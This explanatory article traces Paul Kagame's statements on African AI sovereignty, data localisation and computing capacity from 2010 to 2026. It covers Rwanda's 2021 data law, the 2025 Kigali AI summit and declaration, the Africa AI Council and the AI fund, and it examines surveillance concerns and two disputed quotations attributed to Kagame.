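# Paul Kagame on African AI sovereignty, data ownership and computing capacity

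## Kagame's digital policy before the AI summits, 2010 to 2024

Paul Kagame, President of Rwanda since 2000, argues that Africans should build and deploy artificial intelligence and not only consume what others make. He has co-chaired the Broadband Commission, a United Nations body that promotes fast internet access, since its founding, which Rwanda Express' *Broadband transcends connectivity* (2013) dates to 2010. A profile by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, names the Mexican businessman Carlos Slim as the other co-chair. Kagame also chairs the board of Smart Africa, an alliance of African states for digital policy.

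Smart Africa came out of the first Transform Africa Summit, which Rwanda and ITU hosted in Kigali in late October 2013. The African Union's *The 2013 TransformAfrica Summit* (2013) lists the heads of state of Rwanda, Uganda, Burkina Faso, Gabon, South Sudan, Kenya and Mali as present. According to The Times of Africa, seven heads of state adopted the Smart Africa Manifesto, a promise to lead in using information technology for development. The alliance had 18 member states by May 2017, and the Government of Rwanda's *RwandaWorks* (2023) reports 36 in April 2023, when Kagame chaired a board meeting at Victoria Falls. In 2025, the year the alliance set up its Africa AI Council, Kagame said its original purpose was to invest in broadband and "use connectivity as a springboard to develop more competitively".

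### One clinic, four terms

People debating AI in Africa conflate several ideas. The example of a Rwandan clinic that keeps its patients' records on computer helps to separate them.

Data localisation requires certain data to be stored or processed inside a country. For example, a rule might require a clinic to keep its records on a server in Kigali. Data sovereignty is the broader idea of legal and practical authority over data about a country's people and institutions, wherever the data is held. AI sovereignty is a country's or region's ability to decide how people build, run and govern AI on its territory, without depending on one foreign supplier or state. Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI models, and most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres.

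If the clinic stores its records in Kigali on a server that belongs to a foreign cloud company, it meets the localisation rule. But a court in the company's home country may still order the company to hand over files it holds, so two states have a claim on the same records. If the clinic instead stores its records in Frankfurt with a Rwandan regulator's permission, Rwandan law still binds the clinic, and the regulator can withdraw the permission. Rwanda keeps much of its legal authority, though it would need German help to enforce an order against the host.

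A government can enforce strict data localisation and still have very little AI sovereignty. When a doctor pastes a record into a foreign company's chatbot, the original stays in Kigali but a copy goes to wherever the company's chips are. If the company installed its model on a server in Rwanda, no record would cross the border, but the company would still own the model and could raise the price, change how the model behaves or withdraw it. A Rwandan firm that trained its own model on rented chips abroad would own the model but depend on the chips' owner for computing capacity.

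### Connectivity first

For most of these years Kagame talked about digital access, not AI sovereignty, data ownership or computing capacity. At a youth forum of the Broadband Commission in Kigali on 8 September, Kagame (2011) called broadband "this century's transformative technology" and compared it with electricity. Africa had come late to broadband, he said, but it spreads more easily than earlier technologies did. He wanted governments to harmonise their rules and give private operators a reason to invest in poor markets, so that broadband would not become "another missed opportunity".

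Rwanda relied on a foreign partner to build its 4G network. In New York in September 2013, Kagame criticised the model in which operators build parallel networks in a few profitable areas. He presented Rwanda's joint venture with Korea Telecom as an alternative that would build one wholesale 4G network for every retail provider to use, according to Paul Kagame's website (2013). The venture gave a foreign company a stake in national infrastructure, but Kagame defended it on speed of rollout and price. A year later he said governments should treat broadband like a utility and make it affordable to as many people as possible, according to Paul Kagame's website (2014).

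Kagame repeated the point at the Transform Africa Summits. In Kigali on 10 May 2017, his first priority was that "Africa has to be connected" (Kagame, 2017). Only 20 per cent of Africans had internet access, and the Broadband Commission's target of 50 per cent was three years away. He explained his reasoning most plainly on 7 May 2018, in remarks published in tralac's *President Kagame co-chairs Broadband Commission Meeting, addresses Transform Africa Economic Forum* (2018), saying that digital services in commerce, education and healthcare all "run on top of broadband". On that view, a clinic with no connection gains little from a debate about where its files should be stored.

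Two themes in Kagame's speeches of 2018 and 2019, funding and production, point towards his later argument about AI. Opening the 2018 summit, he rejected the idea that Africa must look abroad to fund large projects, and complained that Africans spend on consumption while "we leave strategic, long-term investing to others" (Paul Kagame's website, 2018). On 15 May, Kagame (2019) asked his audience not to be "empty vessels" who go online only to take in "the content and ideas produced by others". He called for infrastructure and skills in Africa and for common laws across the continent. He later made a similar argument about AI models.

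AI entered Kagame's digital policy slowly. In March 2022 he opened a centre in Kigali focused on data governance and machine learning, and hoped it would help make the new technologies "an equalizing force", according to the World Economic Forum's *Rwanda Launches Centre for Fourth Industrial Revolution, Joins Global Network* (2022). At Victoria Falls in April 2023, he listed ways to digitise African economies, in order: affordable broadband and devices, digital skills, digital identity and cybersecurity, and continental integration. He ended with AI, saying that Africa had "the most to gain" because AI applications could narrow the productivity gap between African firms and their competitors elsewhere, and that Africans should move quickly to "make it work for us". That September in New York he asked for a coordinated approach to AI governance that would protect "everyone, everywhere", according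 to ITU's *Rwandan President addresses SDG Digital* (2023).

A month later, Kagame returned to the subject of access. According to Kagire (2023), in *MWC 2023*, he told a mobile industry congress in Kigali on 17 October that "too many Africans remain offline". He welcomed cheaper 4G data and a smartphone for under 20 dollars, the phone supported by philanthropic money from the co-founder of Netflix.

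Kagame's omissions matter as much for the later debate. In seven full speech texts from September 2011 to October 2023, he never claims that Africans must own their data, demands that data stay on African servers or calls for technology in African languages. Three passages come close to these positions. In 2018 he complained that phone traffic between African countries often leaves the continent and returns, and asked why Africans could not communicate "without having to pay for a visa for the traffic". This complaint about routes and fees does not address data storage, since a call can go directly between two African capitals while both callers' records are kept in Ireland. At Victoria Falls he said that many Africans make little use of the internet partly because it is "in a language they don't understand". He treated this as a digital literacy barrier for users and did not say who should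 build language technology. The third passage concerns Rwanda's data law. In *Opening address of H.E. Paul Kagame, President of the Republic of Rwanda*, Kagame (2022) told a telecommunications conference on 6 June that his country had passed the law to create "a safe enabling environment for both consumers and entrepreneurs". He did not mention its rule on where data must be stored.

### What the 2021 law requires

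Rwandan law had by then gone further than the president's speeches. Law No. 058/2021 on personal data and privacy took effect on 15 October 2021. Arxia's *Rwanda's law on the protection of personal data and privacy* reproduces the English text online. Under Article 50, anyone who controls or processes personal data must store it in Rwanda. They may store it abroad only if the supervisory authority has issued them a registration certificate that specifically authorises it.

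Article 48 separately governs sharing or transferring data to a third party outside the country. The clinic may do this if the authority has approved the transfer after seeing proof of safeguards, or if the patient consents. It may also do so if the transfer is necessary on certain grounds, including a contract with the patient, the public interest, a legal claim, someone's vital interests or a treaty that Rwanda has ratified. A further ground, the clinic's own "compelling legitimate interests", covers only transfers that are not repetitive and concern few people, so it would hardly cover daily use of a foreign chatbot.

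Article 49 also requires a written contract setting out each party's responsibilities, and lets the authority prohibit or suspend a transfer to protect patients' rights. It bars public bodies, when carrying out their functions, from relying on some of the grounds for a transfer, including the authority's approval and contracts with the patient. A state hospital therefore seems to need consent, the public interest or another of the remaining grounds.

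Digital Policy Alert's *Law No. 058/2021 relating to the protection of personal data and privacy* classes the statute as a data localisation requirement. That fits the default in Article 50, but the certificate turns the prohibition into a licensing system, so its strictness depends on how freely the authority grants certificates. The American monitoring group Freedom House gives October 2023 as the deadline for companies to start complying, and knew of no penalties by the end of its 2024 reporting period.

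These articles determine where the clinic's records may go but contain no rule about who owns a model trained on them. The nearest provision, Article 52, requires the holder to destroy data after the retention period so that nobody can reconstruct it in intelligible form. A trained model can sometimes reproduce passages of its training text, so this duty could apply to AI developers, although the article does not explicitly include them.

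### The 2023 AI policy

Rwanda approved its National AI Policy in April 2023, according to *Advancing science through the development of artificial intelligence* (Hanyurwimfura, 2026). A German development programme and The Future Society, a non-profit, helped write the policy.

Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation says in *The National AI Policy* that start-ups and researchers cannot get enough processing power. It proposes first to improve access to international cloud services, and second to make Rwanda a host of cloud infrastructure for the region and the continent, in partnership with "global players". The plan includes a feasibility study, land for data centres and a roadmap towards a very large continental data centre. To reconcile the use of foreign cloud services with the 2021 storage rule, both local and foreign providers would have to register with the national cybersecurity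 agency, which is also the data protection authority, and undergo compliance audits.

The officials worried that too little data was available. Much of it was not digital, and most public and private data remained inaccessible. They planned a task force on data sharing, a programme to make public datasets ready for AI, and a local data industry that would begin with simpler work such as labelling. They measure success by the volume of open data, in bytes, and by the number of times users access or download it, without distinguishing foreign users from Rwandan ones.

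The ministry's summary of the policy does not mention African languages, although over 70 per cent of Rwandans speak only Kinyarwanda, according to Freedom House. In 2026, Hanyurwimfura, a professor at the University of Rwanda, still listed models for local languages among the things Rwanda should develop, and described the country's access to high-performance computing and data centres as inadequate.

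The law and the policy are pragmatic about foreign companies. The state wants to know who holds Rwandan data and to keep the power to refuse permission, but it does not require Rwandans to own the servers or the models.

### Control by the state and control by citizens

Under all the definitions above, a country holds authority. A patient at the clinic may reasonably object that this does nothing for her, since reducing a foreign company's control over her file does not give her control of it if officials in Kigali can read it.

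Under the statute, as printed in Rwanda's *Official Gazette n° Special of 15/10/2021*, she can ask the clinic to erase her data, expect an answer within 30 days and appeal to the supervisory authority. The clinic must report a breach to that authority within 48 hours of learning of it. But Article 46 allows processing without her consent where it is necessary for a duty in the public interest or the exercise of official authority, or where it serves the duties of a public entity. Article 23 removes the right to erasure for similar reasons.

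European data protection law has comparable exceptions, so their presence proves little. Much depends on who oversees their use, and European law requires an independent regulator. Freedom House, citing an analysis by the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19, reports that Rwanda's cybersecurity authority is not independent of the government. ARTICLE 19's *Rwanda data protection bill must incorporate free speech safeguards* (2021) also criticised the draft for lacking provisions on the media's use of personal data. A journalist who obtained files showing misconduct at the clinic could therefore face sanctions under the data protection law.

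A 2013 law also requires communications providers to keep their systems able to intercept messages on demand. The national prosecutor, whom the justice minister appoints, issues the warrants. In urgent cases the prosecutor can issue one orally, followed by a written version within 24 hours. The president appoints the inspectors who check on the system. APC, a network of digital-rights organisations, published a submission to a UN human rights review that describes mass surveillance in Rwanda as institutionalised. Freedom House also reports that government representatives work inside telecommunications companies to carry out surveillance, though this rests on 2018 interviews with anonymous sources.

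The best-known evidence concerns Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli firm NSO Group that takes over a target's phone. In July 2021 Amnesty International and the journalists' group Forbidden Stories found more than 3,500 numbers linked to Rwandan activists, journalists and politicians in a leaked list, and named the Rwandan government as a likely client. The government denied this. A number's presence on the list does not prove that the phone was infected, but investigators found several infections on the phone of Carine Kanimba, who was campaigning for the release of her father, the government critic Paul Rusesabagina. NSO said in 2024 that Rwanda had not been a client since 2021, which leaves open whether it was one before then.

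Rwanda's utilities regulator justified limits on SIM cards per person by saying that criminals were hard to trace. In August 2024 it also began requiring biometric checks for SIM registration and ten-year retention of the data, according to Freedom House's *Rwanda*.

It is less clear how much of this bears on data localisation. Freedom House cut Rwanda's score for the collection of user data from 2 to 1 out of 6 because of the storage rule. But Pegasus works on a phone wherever its owner's files are stored, and none of these findings concerns medical records or a case in which officials used Article 50 to reach someone's data. It is still reasonable to infer a link, because an official in Kigali can put pressure on a local host more easily than on a company in Frankfurt, which has its own lawyers and can turn to German courts. Storage in Frankfurt would, however, expose the patient to German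 authorities, whom she cannot vote out.

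## The Kigali AI summit of April 2025

Rwanda hosted the first Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali on 3 and 4 April 2025, and more than 1,000 people attended. Rwanda already had a law on the storage of personal data and a national AI policy that called for data centres, but Kagame mentioned neither when he spoke on the first day.

In the official text of the speech, Kagame credited AI with raising productivity, improving decisions and reducing human error, and regretted that "geopolitical competition" overshadowed its rise. He said that technological development was "concentrated in a few countries" and that Africa must not be "once again playing catch-up". It had to "adapt, cooperate and compete". The Rwandan newspaper The New Times printed "adopt" instead of "adapt", which would mean only that Africans should take up the technology. Kagame did not explain how Africa could both cooperate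 and compete, but his investment priorities suggest that African states should cooperate with one another to compete with the leading countries.

Kagame put digital infrastructure first, meaning fast internet and electricity, because nobody can deploy AI without them. About 600 million Africans lack reliable electricity, according to News Ghana's *Africa's US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026). Lacina Koné, who runs Smart Africa, says in African Business' *Data is the new oil* that networks reach roughly 85 per cent of Africans but only about half of Africans use the internet, mainly because many cannot afford it. More masts would do little for people who are covered but cannot afford to connect. Kagame's first priority also has more to do with using AI than producing it, since a country could have perfect internet and power and still send every query to a foreign company's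 chips.

Kagame's second point was about the workforce. He said Africa needs "its own data scientists, engineers, and cybersecurity experts", then corrected himself: "Actually, Africa has them." He said Rwanda had set up centres to train young people, and that Africans would soon account for most of the growth in the world's workforce. He saw creativity as the continent's comparative advantage and thought AI could multiply it. If Africa already has the experts, they must lack something other than training. Ben Mohamed (2025), in *Global AI Summit on Africa*, cites estimates from the Center for AI and Digital Policy that Africa has 0.1 per cent of the world's computing power and that less than 5 per cent of its AI talent has access to advanced tools.

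Kagame's third priority was continental integration. He said Africa's "regulatory fragmentation" is a big reason entrepreneurs find it hard to scale their products. A start-up that sells patient-record software in Kigali must satisfy a second data law and a second regulator to sell in Nairobi, and it faces new compliance costs in each additional country. Common rules would spread those costs over a larger market, and Kagame expected states that act together to raise money faster. Rwanda's own 2021 storage rule adds to the fragmentation because it also applies to Kenyan companies that keep records for Rwandan clinics. Kagame did not say whether Rwanda would give up that rule for a common one.

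Near the end, he said Africans should make AI serve them and not let it drive their politics or diplomacy. Some good might come of it, he said, but he feared "terrible things" if Africans gave AI too large a part in political life. He gave no example, but Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Responsible AI in Africa* (2025) describes one that fits. Before South Africa's election of May 2024, the leading opposition party ran an advertisement with an AI-generated image of the national flag burning, which caused an outcry. Kagame's warning does not clearly cover a government that uses AI to watch its critics. Given Freedom House's findings on surveillance in Rwanda, a journalist there might well raise that danger first.

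Kagame did not say who should own African data or where to store it. He did not mention local data centres, chips or African languages, and he mentioned privacy only as a source of "uncertainty".

It is debatable whether Kagame was right to start with cables and power. In African Business' *Africa forges own AI path at Kigali summit*, the Cape Town analyst Menzi Ndhlovu similarly argues that Africa must fix basic infrastructure before it talks about "grand technical plans". Darlington Akogo, who founded an AI health company in Accra and attended the summit, reports that people there saw computing as Africa's biggest challenge. The two men may have different goals. People need electricity and a connection to use AI, but they also need chips to build it, which Africa must do if it means to "compete".

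### Two unconfirmed quotations

Two sources attribute stronger statements to Kagame. *Key takeaways from the Global AI Summit on Africa* (Ochieng, 2025), an article for the UN Development Programme (UNDP), quotes him as saying that "Africa must not be just a market for AI but an active player". The African AI Narrative newsletter *Africa's Global AI Moment* reports him as saying that Africa cannot afford to be "passive consumers of AI built elsewhere".

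Neither sentence is in the official text. That text is probably a transcript rather than a script written beforehand, because it includes Kagame's loose closing remarks and his references to earlier speakers. The New Times and PC Tech Magazine's *Global AI Summit* (2025) quote the speech at length but include neither sentence. Ben Mohamed prints the UNDP quotation, but in the same words and beside photographs credited to UNDP, so this is hardly independent confirmation.

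The UNDP quotation goes on to call for strong infrastructure, trained people and "inclusive AI", which reads like a summary of the speech that somebody put in quotation marks. The newsletter's sentence may have a similar origin. On the day of the speech, The Southern African Times' *African Leaders Advocate for Inclusive AI, Innovation, and Connectivity at Kigali Summit* (2025) paraphrased Kagame as warning against being a "passive consumer" of technology, without quoting him. At the same summit, Crystal Rugege, who heads the Rwandan centre that co-hosted it, described young Africans as eager to use AI "not just as consumers but as pioneers", according to BB Kigali FM's *President Kagame addresses the inaugural Global AI Summit in Kigali*. The newsletter is also careless elsewhere, giving the summit's declaration 54 signatory nations instead of 52 and listing two people as members of the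 Africa AI Council who are not.

Some doubt remains because the African Union lists Kagame on a leaders' panel at the summit, where he may have said more. Rwanda TV streamed the event, so a recording could settle the question. Until someone finds the sentences in a recording, neither can be attributed to him. Their idea is close to his 2019 "empty vessels" remark, which may be why they sound plausible.

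### Gnassingbé on dependence, Koné on data

Togo's president, Faure Gnassingbé, spoke more directly about dependence. Sabiiti's *Global AI Summit on Africa Opens in Rwanda With Ambitious Commitments* quotes him as saying that it "would be wise" for Africa to rest its hopes on "the sole willingness and generosity of our partners". The reporter has almost certainly dropped a "not", because Gnassingbé goes on to call for Africa to have its own strategic capacity. BB Kigali FM paraphrases him as saying that Africa should develop its own technology and not rely on others. A stronger line, "Our data is our sovereignty", comes from the newsletter that misreports other things, and is no safer to use than its quotation from Kagame.

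Gnassingbé also said that AI should not serve only "a connected urban minority" and leave out informal workers and young people in the countryside. Discussions of sovereignty tend to overlook this problem, which could remain even if a government owned every server in the country.

In his interview with African Business before the summit, Koné made the strongest claim about data: "Our view is that African data must stay in Africa." He argued that the "battle for the future is the battle for data" because progress in AI depends on large amounts of digital data, and that Africa therefore needs common policies and "its own data centres". He said Africa had 152 of the world's 8,000 data centres and called this "a real danger".

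Unlike Gnassingbé, Koné gave both a reason and a remedy, and his case on data ownership is the stronger one. Its main difficulty is Africa's shortage of data centres. By his count the continent has just under 2 per cent of the world's data centres, and News Ghana puts its share of capacity below 1 per cent. If African states banned their data from leaving now, hospitals and banks would compete for scarce space, and prices would probably rise. Keeping data in Africa also does not give Africans the chips or the models.

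Koné's rule also covers the whole continent, whereas the laws differ by country. He would presumably accept a Rwandan patient's file being stored on a server in Nairobi, but Rwandan law treats Nairobi as foreign, just as it does Frankfurt. His plan therefore depends on the harmonised rules that Kagame asked for. Koné runs the alliance whose board Kagame chairs, but this does not mean that Kagame shares his demand.

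Koné also called for AI in African languages, asking, "Why not train AI to speak our languages?", according to EAUR Magazine. He told African Business that AI could include people who speak neither Arabic nor any of the continent's official languages of European origin. A Smart Africa speaker warned at a UN forum later that year that if outsiders train AI in Africa's more than 2,000 languages, it will carry the trainers' cultural bias, according to IGF's *AI Readiness in Africa in a Shifting Geopolitical Landscape* (2025).

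### The Africa Declaration on AI

On 4 April ministers and officials signed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence. The copy in AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists 52 states, the African Union and Smart Africa. Of Africa's 54 UN members, only Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of Congo are missing. The declaration sets no deadlines or penalties, so each government can choose whether to carry it out.

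The first guiding principle lists sovereignty, alongside inclusivity and diversity, as something that should benefit all African communities. The drafters did not define the term. A later clause on markets is more practical. In it, the signatories promise an "Africa-first" approach to buying AI and say they want to use the continent's free trade area to help products cross borders. Government preference for African suppliers could help local developers more than a statement of principle, though clinics might pay more or get weaker tools.

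The signatories promise a framework for African open datasets and open AI models, covering health, farming, education and climate. They will set common formats, exchange protocols and encryption standards, in line with national data protection laws. To "safeguard African data", they will adopt practices that protect consumers, protect intellectual property and lead to "equitable benefits". The governance clause adds "robust frameworks for cross-border data flows".

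None of this requires data to stay in Africa, and much of it encourages sharing. Anyone can copy an open dataset, so a company in California could train a model on one and sell the model back to Africans. The clause on intellectual property might allow licences that require something in return, but the signatories did not say so. Koné wanted to hold data back because it is valuable, while the declaration's drafters hoped to create value by sharing it. States could do both by restricting patient files and sharing rainfall records, for example, but the declaration does not distinguish between such kinds of data.

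On computing capacity, the signatories went well beyond Kagame's speech. They promised "distributed sovereign compute infrastructure" for every region, affordable high-performance computing for universities, research centres and start-ups, and regional data centres joined by a fast continental network. "Sovereign" is again undefined. It might cover a data centre in Nairobi that an American company owns, fills with its own chips and can switch off, or it might require African owners.

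No clause in the declaration mentions languages. The nearest phrases are "diverse cultural contexts" in the principles and "diversity" in the data clause. A government could pay for a Hausa speech dataset under the promise on open data, but it could also keep every promise with systems that work only in English, French, Portuguese and Arabic.

### The $60 billion fund

The best-known figure from the Kigali summit is the $60 billion target for an Africa AI Fund. Under the investment clause, the fund "will be established" with public, private and philanthropic capital to pay for infrastructure, companies, training and research. The clause does not specify any contributors, a manager or a date, and the signatories did not say how governments, development banks and investors would divide the cost.

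By January 2026 the fund still existed largely on paper, according to News Ghana. A Senegalese official had said in May 2025 that nothing concrete would happen before the next African Union summit, and that summit passed without a clear plan. A Moroccan representative was more hopeful because the fund at least had a cost estimate. News Ghana makes some errors, such as counting the Democratic Republic of Congo among the signatories, but other coverage agrees on the main point. In May 2026 The New Times (2026) still called the money a "$60 billion pledge" and did not name anyone who had pledged it.

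African governments have limited ability to pay. African public debt averaged 66 per cent of GDP in 2024, and more than 20 countries were in debt distress or at high risk of it, according to African Development Bank figures cited by News Ghana. The same article puts the continent's yearly shortfall in infrastructure funding at between $68 billion and $100 billion, which is more than the entire AI fund.

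Money is reaching African AI by other routes:

- The Gates Foundation committed $7.5 million over three years to an AI hub in Rwanda, announced at the summit.
- The African Development Bank and UNDP launched an "AI 10 Billion Initiative" in February 2026 and were still moving it "from launch to delivery" in October, according to UNDP (2026).
- The United Arab Emirates is backing a $1 billion programme for AI in African education, agriculture and infrastructure, as Njaaga, in *UAE commits $1 billion to AI projects in Africa*, reports.

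These schemes are separate, so their sums do not count toward the Kigali total. In November 2026 Akinwumi Adesina, a former president of the African Development Bank, proposed another, a $10 billion fund to anchor a wider $50 billion plan, according to *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front* (Whitehead, 2026). None of these accounts identifies anyone who has paid into the fund announced in Kigali.

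### The Africa AI Council

The Council has progressed slowly, but further than the fund. Smart Africa launched it at a meeting in Rabat and planned to present its 15 members in Kigali, according to Capital Business' *Africa AI Council launched to boost continental competitiveness* (2025). However, the Council still had no members when the declaration's signatories endorsed it, and Smart Africa kept taking nominations until 12 September, as iAfrica (2025) reported.

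The board that Kagame chairs formally established the Council in November 2025, after more than 400 applications. According to allAfrica's announcement, *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025), the Council's job is to give "strategic, actionable recommendations", so it advises governments but cannot bind them. News Ghana describes it as the fund's intended overseer, but the declaration does not give it that role. Koné said in the announcement that Africa should become "a creator, not merely a consumer" of AI. Others had credited similar words to Kagame in April, but that attribution is less clear.

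Seven Council members are government ministers, including Rwanda's Paula Ingabire. Of the eight independent members, four work for Google, Microsoft, the Gates Foundation and the African arm of the French telecoms company Orange. If the Council ever considers Koné's demand that data stay in Africa, companies that sell cloud services from abroad will have a say in its advice. These companies also own chips and models that African states lack, which is a reason to include them. The declaration does not mention African languages, but they have advocates on the Council in Chenai Chair, who directs the Masakhane African Languages Hub, and Vukosi Marivate, who co-founded the South African language-technology company Lelapa AI.

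The Council first met in person in March 2026, at a mobile industry congress in Barcelona. Wolfenden (2026), in *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council's First In-Person Meeting*, mentions progress on policy, training and partnerships but no specific decision. The Council now has six working groups, on infrastructure, data, talent, markets, investment and governance. None of them focuses on safety, although Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* had urged the Council to convene a temporary group on AI safety and security.

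On 1 December 2026, Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance launched an "AI Leaders Collective" to help these groups. Officials, researchers and business people will work in short sprints, each on one question that a working group has chosen, according to Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026). The organisers have not given dates for the first sprints or explained how they will choose participants.

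## Kagame's speeches from October 2025 to the end of 2026

In October 2025, six months after the Kigali AI summit, Kagame spoke at the Mobile World Congress, a telecoms gathering in the same city. According to the official text, he asked governments and companies to harmonise their policies so that "our data and payment systems" could "flow securely across borders". He said the African Union, regional blocs and Smart Africa were already working towards a single digital market, and that their cooperation would "scale African solutions globally, while retaining their value here".

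In that last phrase, "their" refers to the solutions, so it is not a demand to keep data in Africa. A Rwandan payments company could store its records in Ireland and still pay its staff, taxes and dividends in Kigali, while an American competitor could store every record in Kigali and send the profits home. Kagame did not say whether he wanted to retain value through ownership, taxes or jobs. His example of an African innovation was mobile money, which began by serving people without bank accounts and grew, he said, into a global model.

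Kagame spent only a few lines of the speech on AI. He seemed more worried that "only a fraction of Africans are connected", which could cause new technology to widen inequality.

### Data flows and data embassies

Kagame's request that data flow freely within Africa is compatible with Koné's demand that data stay on the continent. Rwanda's rule requires storage in the country, so his request is compatible with it only if the regulator readily grants certificates or African states agree on common rules.

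Other leaders also asked for both at the Africa Forward Summit, a meeting of African and French leaders in Nairobi in May 2026. Their declaration promotes African-owned data systems and makes cross-border data flows a priority (Techweez, 2026). They wanted investment to follow the African Union's data policy framework and the digital trade protocol of the continent's free trade area (People Daily, 2026). A judge would need more specific rules to decide between two countries' claims to the same file.

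*African leaders champion sovereign data to strengthen economic security and continental integration* (UNECA, 2026) describes a UN Economic Commission for Africa conference in Tangier where Mozambique's communications minister, Américo Muchanga, said states should classify their data and decide what to keep on their own premises or in "sovereign clouds". Participants also proposed "data embassies" as a way for countries to pool demand and resources while keeping the data's economic value in Africa. In a data embassy, a state keeps data in another country's data centre, and the host agrees that the owner's law governs it, much as it would respect the archives of a foreign embassy.

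Suppose Rwanda and Kenya share a data centre near Nairobi. Neither government needs enough computing to fill an efficient data centre alone, so they split the cost of power, cooling and guards. Rwanda stores its clinics' records on one set of servers, and Kenya stores its hospitals' records on another. Kenya promises by treaty that its police and courts will not search or seize the Rwandan servers without Rwanda's consent. Rwanda also encrypts its files and keeps the keys in Kigali. Kenyan law applies to the Kenyan servers as usual.

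Suppose a Kenyan prosecutor wants the medical file of a suspect treated in Kigali. Without the treaty, she could order the data centre's operator to hand it over. Under the treaty, she must ask Rwanda, which keeps legal authority over the file even though it is stored abroad. Rwandan officials then decide under Rwandan law.

Next, researchers in Nairobi want to train a diagnostic model on both countries' records. The servers are a few metres apart, but the researchers need permission from both states because the treaty gives neither country a right to use the other's data. If both agree, the researchers could train the model inside the building and take out only the trained model. The treaty would have to specify who owns the model, since legal authority over the records does not determine this. Much of the value that Kagame wants to keep in Africa would depend on this clause.

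The arrangement is weaker in practice than in law. Encryption protects files in storage, but servers normally decrypt records to process them, and an operator with access to the machines might read them then. If an American company owns the operator, an American court could order that company to hand over data, and a treaty between Rwanda and Kenya would not bind the court. Kenya could also cut the power during a dispute, leaving Rwanda with legal authority over records it could not reach. A second copy in Kigali would guard against this but reduce the savings. Rwanda's regulator would also have to certify the site, or parliament would have to change the storage rule.

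Data can move between African countries and stay under national control if the sending country's law still applies to it and someone in the receiving country will enforce that law. This benefits the Rwandan government more than a patient in Kigali, because a data embassy in Kenya would keep Kenyan officials from accessing her file but leave Rwandan officials with the same access as before.

### Conakry, November 2025

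At the Transform Africa Summit in Conakry, Guinea, on 12 November 2025, Kagame said that Africa's success with AI would depend partly on speed but also on "which problems we choose to apply it to", The New Times reported. He said the greatest gains would come from applying it to problems that match Africa's circumstances and development needs. He expected AI to add 5 per cent to Rwanda's GDP through sectors including healthcare, education and agriculture, but gave no date or method for the estimate.

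A country that chooses which problems to tackle with AI has some control, even if it owns no models. A health ministry, for example, can decide to use AI against malaria and do so with a rented American system, though it still depends on the system's owner. Kagame blamed slow progress on a lack of investment in digital infrastructure, skills and regulatory frameworks. He praised Smart Africa for creating the Africa AI Council and "structuring the AI Fund".

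He then discussed people's worries about jobs, privacy and the safety of AI, calling some "completely unjustified" and others "just fear of the unknown". He did not say which worries he meant, and neither description allows for a well-founded one. Yet in April he had warned of "terrible things" if Africans let AI into their politics too far. A Rwandan journalist who has read about the Pegasus list has a specific reason to worry about privacy, which Kagame did not address in the speech.

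On jobs, Kagame said that science and technology "are not here to replace anyone" and that new technology had almost always left humanity better off. The second claim, even if true, does not establish the first, because a society can become richer while some workers lose their livelihoods. Kagame proposed nothing for those workers beyond learning to "adapt and live with it".

### Nairobi and Kigali, May 2026

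The programme in the Africa Forward Summit's *Round table on AI and digital* lists Kagame as a co-chair of the leaders' discussion on AI, held in Nairobi on 12 May 2026. The organisers, not Kagame, wrote that Africa urgently needed investment in "data sovereignty" and should enter the age of AI "not as a passive consumer" but as a co-designer.

His reported remarks from that day come from a session on energy and green industry. In remarks that allAfrica published, he said that many promises to Africa "have never materialized into anything tangible", but that Africans had to "take responsibility before anyone else". The argument could also apply to AI funding, although he did not make that connection.

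He was harsher about outside powers at the Africa CEO Forum in Kigali the same month. *At Africa CEO Forum, Kagame Says Africa Must Stop Waiting for Permission* (Mwasa, 2026) reports that he accused powerful countries of lecturing Africans about democracy and human rights while taking what they own. He said those powers were fighting over critical minerals while Africa was "silent or losing most of it cheaply". He wanted African countries to act together and told the audience, "We must be able to say no."

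Mwasa's account of the conversation contains nothing about AI or data. The complaint about minerals applies only partly to data. Unlike a mine that exports its ore, a hospital that sends a copy of its records abroad keeps the originals, but it loses the power to bargain over who else may use the records.

### Computing power and the "pivot" in Geneva

Kagame made his fullest statement on AI at ITU's AI for Good summit in Geneva on 8 July 2026. In the official text, he again set out three priorities. The first was infrastructure, as in April 2025, but he now put "computational power" ahead of connectivity and energy. He had not mentioned computational power in his 2025 speeches in Kigali and Conakry. He said all three kinds of infrastructure "must be more readily accessible", and that governments and companies should achieve this together.

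Kagame speaks of building AI, but his goal of access to computing capacity is modest, because a start-up that rents foreign chips already has it. He did not ask for African ownership of chips or data centres.

Skills came second on both occasions. In Geneva, Kagame said that talent exists everywhere "but the opportunity to use it does not", which fits his April 2025 remark that Africa already has its experts. He also told educational institutions to keep re-evaluating their courses.

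The third priority changed from continental integration to accountability. Kagame wanted AI governance to "build trust and transparency, not further divide us". The change may reflect his audience, since common African rules matter more at a meeting in Kigali than at a UN summit in Switzerland. He also softened his position. In Conakry he had called some fears unjustified, but eight months later he conceded that "there are many answers we still don't have" about AI.

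Kagame cited Rwanda's Health Intelligence Centre as an example of AI in government. It collects data from across the healthcare system in real time and uses AI to predict disease outbreaks. This could save lives, but it also puts a great deal of information about patients in one place. He did not say who supplies the centre's AI models, where it stores the data or what patients can find out about how their data is used.

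Near the end he announced a change of direction. "Bridging the connectivity gap has always been our top priority," he said. "But now, we have to pivot." He probably meant that investment in AI should no longer wait until everyone is online, because he still listed connectivity under his first priority. A literal pivot away from connectivity would come too soon for many people. UNECA reports that nearly one billion Africans live within reach of a mobile signal but remain offline, and someone who cannot afford a phone will get little from a new AI model.

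He closed by saying that Africans "are no longer satisfied to be passive consumers of technology" and want "to build and deploy it at scale". These words closely resemble the sentences that two publications attributed to him after the Kigali summit. They can safely be quoted as his position in July 2026, but they do not prove that he said the same thing there fifteen months earlier.

### The AI for Good Global Commission

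In Geneva Kagame also launched the AI for Good Global Commission, which he co-chairs with Marc Benioff, head of the American software company Salesforce. ITU convened the commission and provides its staff. According to KT Press' *‘I Thought I Needed a Break’*, Kagame had meant to step back after his years on the Broadband Commission, but he called the new role "a very good task to carry out".

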